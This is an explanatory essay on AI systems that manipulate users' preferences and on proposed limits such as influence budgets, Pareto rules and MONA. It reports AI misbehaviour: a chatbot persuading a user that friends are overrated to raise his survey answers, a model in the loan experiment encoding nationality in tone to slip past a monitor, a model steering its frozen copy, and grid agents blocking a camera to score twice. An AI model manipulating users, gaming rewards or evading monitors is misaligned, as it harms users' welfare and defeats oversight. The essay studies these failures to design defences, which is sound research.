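Supporters of the penalty can argue that its mistakes are less dangerous. A penalty with the wrong baseline misses some harmful shifts and blocks some good ones, whereas training on a wrong welfare measure teaches the system to exploit the error, as when Tom's chatbot raises his survey answer by persuading him that friends are overrated.

But a penalized system is also optimized against an imperfect model of its users. Training favours policies with high engagement and a small *estimated* shift, and some estimates are small only because the model has missed the shift. Suppose designers compare 1,000 equally good policies, and each policy's score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The policy that looks best will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, whether the errors come from the estimated shift or from estimated welfare.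 In the 2022 recommender simulation, training against a learned user model worsened results only slightly, but that model used the correct choice rule.

If the baseline is wrong, the penalty can also reward a system for shifting a user's preferences. Suppose Ines opens 32 per cent of sensational stories and would stay at 32 without the feed, but the user model predicts that she would have drifted to 45. If the penalty is one point for each percentage point between her taste and the baseline, the feed avoids a 13-point penalty by moving her to 45, even if this brings no extra clicks.

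Moving her past 45 per cent would not improve the feed's objective, however, unless the extra clicks outweighed the penalty. A welfare measure that counted a taste for scandal as happiness would reward every further increase, up to 100 per cent. So the claimed asymmetry is partly right. An error in the baseline can move a user the wrong way, but the size of the error limits how far, while an error in the welfare measure may have no such limit. This limit depends on the system measuring Ines's present taste correctly, since a shift that the model can't detect isn't penalized. It also requires a distance that is never negative, unlike the one in the 2022 penalty. And it applies only to harm that the penalty itself encourages. A baseline that stops a patient from recovering can harm that patient as much as any manipulation.

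Uncertainty about welfare can also lead a system to manipulate people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can change what a person wants and assigns a 1 per cent probability to the person's real preferences being whatever they want after manipulation. Leaving the person alone is worth 10. Manipulation would create wants that are easy to satisfy, making the result worth 500 by the new preferences but only 6 by the original ones. The expected value of manipulating is then $0.01\times500+0.99\times6=10.94$, so the system manipulates the person. The small doubt matters because the system can choose which new wants to create. A penalty on the change in preferences would directly lower the value of manipulating.

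The damage also depends on how designers use an estimate. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) uses estimated welfare as a filter instead of a target. A simulated recommender for outings ranks places in the usual way, then withholds suggestions that fail a filter. One filter requires a high enough probability that the trip will be worthwhile, and the other requires that the user is unlikely to miss a much better option. The share of simulated travellers harmed was about 30 per cent lower with filtering than with the standard recommender.

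Uğurel and Yabe then changed one setting at a time, and both filters still beat the standard recommender in 34 of 35 tests. In the remaining test, they doubled the recommender's uncertainty. The regret-based filter then rejected many good suggestions, and average value per trip fell to 0.065, below the standard recommender's 0.083. The probability-based filter still reached 0.228. The regret-based filter failed much as an over-cautious penalty does, although the estimated quantity was welfare. Using the estimate as a filter is therefore safer than using it as a target, but the recommender can still pick a harmful suggestion that the filter wrongly lets through.

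### Data that would improve the estimates

Randomly assigning some users to a neutral feed would help most with estimating the baseline, because the comparison requires few assumptions about psychology. The company would still need a psychological assumption to infer users' preferences from their choices.

Randomization can also help separate temptation from value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest studying the effect of adding breaks to a platform, which give the user's reflective side a chance to take over. Suppose an average visit lasts five items. If $q$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.75, three of the five come after the user has lost interest, and many users will leave at a break. If $q$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0, users stay only while they are interested, so a break makes little difference. A company could insert breaks at random and compare their effect across kinds of content.

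A company can also compare behaviour with what people say they intend to do. Suppose people say before a visit that they want to view two items, and on average they view five. In the model, the two wanted items imply that $q$ is 0.5, and the three unwanted ones imply that $p$ is 0.75. The value of the visit also depends on $v$. With $W=1$, it is $2(v-1)-3$, which is positive only if $v$ is above 2.5. To find $v$, the company has to ask people what they got out of the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of such answers to learn where engagement and satisfaction rise together, and relying on the much larger behavioural records only there. They also warn against just minimizing unwanted use, because it would also be zero if people never visited.

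Intentions recorded before the system has had much influence are better evidence for a baseline than early clicks, because they are less likely to reflect temptation. But they only describe what someone wants at that point. Estimating a natural trajectory also requires forecasting how those wants would have changed without the system.

Repeated interviews would help most with welfare. An interviewer can ask Tom why he is more satisfied than he was three months ago, and whether he has found friends or stopped expecting any. But the interviews may change what he wants. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.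 Researchers could measure this effect by interviewing a random half of the users and comparing how both halves behave afterwards. If they also use the interviews to estimate a baseline, they need to ask users of the neutral feed the same questions on the same schedule, or the comparison will mix the effect of the feed with the effect of being interviewed.

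## Long-horizon training within limits on influence

Designers can't estimate a user's natural preferences or welfare well enough to rely on either estimate alone, but they can combine the two remedies by training a system to optimize long-term outcomes while limiting how much it may change its users. The penalized long-horizon recommender from 2022 did this in part, but under a penalty a system can still influence users whenever the added reward outweighs the penalty. Stricter designs forbid some kinds of influence, cap the total amount, or withhold the later reward that influence would produce.

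### Leaving the natural course unchanged

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose *constrained real-time reward*. The system's reward at each step $t$, written $r_t$, follows the user's preferences at that step, but it may use only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would have without it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{H-1}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

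Suppose Ines will grow more interested in politics before an election and less interested afterwards, with or without her feed. The feed is allowed to plan over the whole campaign, for example by showing her a slow background report in the first week to make later stories easier to follow. But it must not strengthen her interest, prolong it or hold it back. The rule also protects Derek, whose assistant would push him into poetry if it judged the outcome by his initial or natural preferences. The assistant must not persuade him to become a poet, because becoming one would change what he wants.

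The rule also forbids every improvement on the natural course, so a therapy chatbot could not help a patient recover any faster than he would have alone. Taken literally, it even forbids a chatbot from telling someone their train is cancelled, because the news would change their cognitive state, which includes beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they concede that separating beliefs from preferences is very hard.

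### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues' other proposal allows influence if nobody the user might become would object to it. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function that the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the policy, judged throughout by $\theta$. Inaction always passes this test. The full objective, *ParetoUD*, therefore also requires the policy to be Pareto efficient among those that pass, which means that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the rest.

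In the researchers' example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either career. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career. Unlike a weighted average of selves, it doesn't require the different selves to rate their lives on a common scale. But it gives no reason to choose one career over the other, so an arbitrary detail of the training could determine Taylor's career.

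The two rules can forbid different actions. Suppose an AI trainer must pick one action for Diana, the tired gym user, and repeat it at every step. The ratings in the first and last rows come from Carroll and colleagues, and the other two rows are invented.

| Action | Rating by tired Diana | Rating by energized Diana | Changes her preferences? | Constrained real-time reward | Unambiguous desirability |
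|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | 10 | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Play quiet music | 12 | 8 | No | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Suggest a short walk | 15 | 40 | Yes | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Nudge her to the gym | −100 | 100 | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |

When all four actions are available, constrained real-time reward selects the music and ParetoUD selects the walk. If the trainer can't suggest a walk, ParetoUD permits only inaction, because every other action is worse by one of Diana's two standards. If the trainer can't play music, constrained real-time reward permits only inaction, because every other action changes her. Both rules permit only inaction in the original example, where the trainer can only nudge her or leave her alone.

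Both rules also depend on what counts as inaction. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, both lead the recommender to show news, but only because the researchers treat news as the inactive policy, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, ParetoUD would forbid replacing any of it with news, because a trusting user rates clickbait at 4 and news at 3 on the payoffs used earlier. Constrained real-time reward would also forbid the switch at every step but the last, because news would restore trust that the user would otherwise have lost. A company with a harmful product could therefore satisfy either rule by changing nothing.

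A policy that all of a person's selves prefer can also leave the person worse off. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and who rates his current intake at −1. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and drinks two. His original self would rate drinking two units at 0. His anxious self rates it at −5, but would rate drinking only one unit even lower. Both selves therefore prefer that the system frighten him, and the paper's appendix lists this as the ParetoUD policy, although the rating he gives his days falls from −1 to −5. The researchers mark the case as hard to assess.

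ParetoUD more often errs by forbidding too much. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, his present self would prefer a chatbot that left him alone to one that changed his mind, so the rule forbids the chatbot to change his mind. A more persuasive system also faces a stricter test, because it can turn its users into more kinds of people, and each of these possible selves can block a policy. *Constructive Alignment* criticizes the rule on similar grounds and predicts that it would often recommend inaction in real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, but reply that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

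### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran allow a limited amount of influence. Their system maximizes $\widehat R^\star(\tau)$, its estimate of a person's well-being over a whole trajectory $\tau$, which includes their circumstances, beliefs and preferences. To measure influence, they compare the user's average preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

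$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The influence limits are a total budget $B$ and a cap $\delta_{\max}$ that applies at every step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le B,\qquad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all }t.$$

Suppose designers measure Ines's chance of opening a sensational story against a baseline of 32 per cent over a hundred steps. They set a budget of 100 points for the total deviation and a cap of 5 points at any one step. A very persuasive feed could hold her chance 20 points from the baseline for five steps if only the budget applied, or 5 points away for all hundred steps, a total of 500, if only the cap applied. Under both limits, it could hold her chance 5 points away for twenty steps or 1 point away for all hundred. Her original drift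 from 32 to 52 per cent would have used almost ten times the budget.

The budget counts a lasting change again at every step, so early changes use more of it than late ones. If the feed showed Ines sensational stories at the start and her taste then stayed at its new level, five stories would use nearly the whole budget. If the feed showed them at the end of the period instead, it could show her about thirty before reaching the same total. The cap would reduce that to about twenty-five, but effects beyond the hundredth step would still not be counted.

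The formulas also have two fixable gaps. The cap limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any time, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. A system could therefore move someone the full permitted distance in one step. To limit speed, the formula would have to restrict how much the divergence can grow from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. A feed that was equally likely to make a moderate reader a partisan of the left or of the right could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget. Designers could avoid this by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

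### Limits on conflict and regret

Kanwal and Tran set further limits because a small change can also be bad. They distinguish several layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to general values. *Inner coherence* limits the conflict between them. For example, someone may take on more work to support their family and end up with no time for it. *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied people may be at the end, when they look back on what happened and on the alternatives that were readily available. In symbols,

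$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon_{\text{coh}},\qquad D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures disagreement between the layers in the person's present situation, $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures dissatisfaction by the person's final preferences, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are the amounts that designers will tolerate. A fifth condition forbids a system to increase, on average, the factual errors that shape what a person wants.

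A policy has to satisfy every limit, so one limit can rule out a policy that another allows. If Derek's assistant made him a poet and he was still unhappy at the end, the assistant would fail the reflective endorsement test. A recommender that converted Bob would pass that test, because the converted Bob is content. But it would probably exceed the limit on factual error, and the influence budget if that was small enough.

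Tom's case is harder. A chatbot that persuades him that friends are overrated leaves him satisfied and may even reduce his inner conflict, since he stops wanting company he doesn't have. Whether friends are overrated is not a factual question either. So only the influence limits could stop the chatbot, and they restrict how much his preferences change, regardless of direction. Joining a choir might change them just as much. If both changes fit within the budget and the chatbot estimates well-being from Tom's survey answers, it will steer him toward solitude, which raises his answers more. The budget would still prevent the chatbot from shifting his preferences further, which an unrestricted system would do if that raised his answers even more.

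The limits can also rule out every policy. Suppose a man's addiction will keep his wants in conflict with his values unless someone intervenes. Following a baseline of no intervention would then break the coherence limit, while a treatment that changed him enough to end the conflict could break the influence limit. Kanwal and Tran recognize part of this problem. They write that this baseline is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination, and suggest that an educational system might use a human tutor as its baseline instead.

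The paper calls the limits meta-preferences, which suggests that users should set them, but it gives no procedure for asking users. It describes the size of the budget, the distance measure, the tolerances and the baseline as modelling decisions that carry moral commitments. It doesn't specify any of them, though it recommends stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A company that set its own budget would have a reason to make it large, so a regulator might set a maximum and let users choose a lower one. The paper is a formal sketch without experiments, so it offers no evidence that a system could stay within these limits and still be useful.

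### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, combines a short horizon with concern for the future. Farquhar and colleagues reward each action as soon as the system takes it, using its immediate reward $r^I$ and an *approval* reward $r^A$:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big).$$

The approval comes from an overseer, either a person or another model, who forecasts how much the action will help later. Later rewards never count towards earlier actions. The system can therefore learn to take a step whose benefit comes much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why the step is a good idea.

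The paper uses the causal diagrams introduced earlier to prove a theorem about incentives. When an agent trained with MONA takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive on the present state $s_i$ and the present rewards $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary long-horizon agent has a control incentive on all of them. The difference arises because, under MONA, no chain of arrows leads from the action through a later state to any reward the agent is trained on. But the agent still has an incentive to control $r^A_i$, so it gains by making the overseer think that an action will turn out well.

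One experiment shows how an early step can influence a later decision. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time.

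The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards at each step, but its rewriting was not rewarded for the later decision. It scored about as well as was possible without nationality, and the swap made no difference.

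The result depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In another version, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the reward it received as the approval. The trained model soon learned to steer the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer approval based on an overseer's forecast to approval based on simulated outcomes.

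### A later test

MONA's third experiment used a toy grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the original team's released data for this task. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath's analysis confirms what the original data show but does not independently replicate the experiment.

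Heath also replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one made of two simple classifiers. One predicted intended behaviour, the other predicted cheating, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. In the original work, the method could tolerate a noisy forecast, but with a lot of noise the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, and longer horizons made cheating more likely.

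Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which developers could still monitor and correct. The method also prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseer fails to foresee. They give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant.

### If the overseer forecast a user's welfare

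Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on programming, loans and the toy grid, so using it to protect a user's welfare would extend their work. Heath suggests a similar use for recommenders, and describes gradual changes in users' preferences as a way of cheating over many steps. Heath thinks the main difficulty would be building an approval signal that captures "genuine user value" instead of engagement.

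With a good forecast, the method would account for delayed harm without lengthening the horizon. In the clickbait example, an overseer who looks one step ahead would give clickbait at most 5 points (4 now and up to 1 at the next step) and news 7 (3 now and 4 at the next step), so the recommender would show news. The overseer would also judge each reply or recommendation separately, so developers would not have to work out which of 300 conversations had produced a survey answer.

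Tom's chatbot would also lose its incentive to make him content with less, because his survey answer three months later would play no part in the reward. An overseer who correctly expected solitude to lower his welfare and the choir to raise it would approve of the choir.

But the overseer still has to decide whose preferences count. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best long-horizon policy, MONA produces a policy that is also optimal over the long horizon. If Bob's overseer counted his enjoyment after conversion, then over ten steps, showing him conspiracy content now would lose 100 and lead to an expected 900, for a total of 800. Leaving him alone now would give a reward of 10, and converting him at the next step would add 700, for a total of 710. The system would therefore convert him at once, even though it optimizes only one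 step ahead. MONA protects Bob only if his overseer doesn't count that later enjoyment as a benefit.

Developers also need to check the forecasts against what happens to people, but doing so can bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Suppose a developer trains the overseer on users' later survey answers, trains the chatbot on the overseer's approval, and repeats the process every few months. If people whom the chatbot has persuaded to live without friends give high ratings, the overseer learns to approve of that persuasion. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in myopic recommenders that are repeatedly retrained on their own results. The developer could reduce the risk by checking forecasts against evidence harder to inflate, such as independent interviews, or against the experience of people who never used the system.

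A single step can also influence a user a great deal. A long conversation might change someone's mind about their marriage. If the whole conversation counts as one step, MONA does not remove the incentive to do this when the result raises approval. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. It would also help if someone other than the user were the overseer, because a reply can persuade the person who rates it.

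Smaller steps, however, make gradual change easier to miss. In the version where Ines opens 32 per cent of sensational stories and 30 per cent of dry reports, each sensational story gains 0.02 clicks and moves her taste by 0.2 percentage points. An overseer who thinks the full drift to 52 per cent is as bad as losing ten clicks should subtract 0.1 from the approval of each of the hundred stories, which is enough to make the feed show dry reports instead. But an overseer who looks at one story at a time may see nothing to object to, just as Ines saw nothing. A separate limit on the total change in her taste would stop the drift even if the overseer approved every story.
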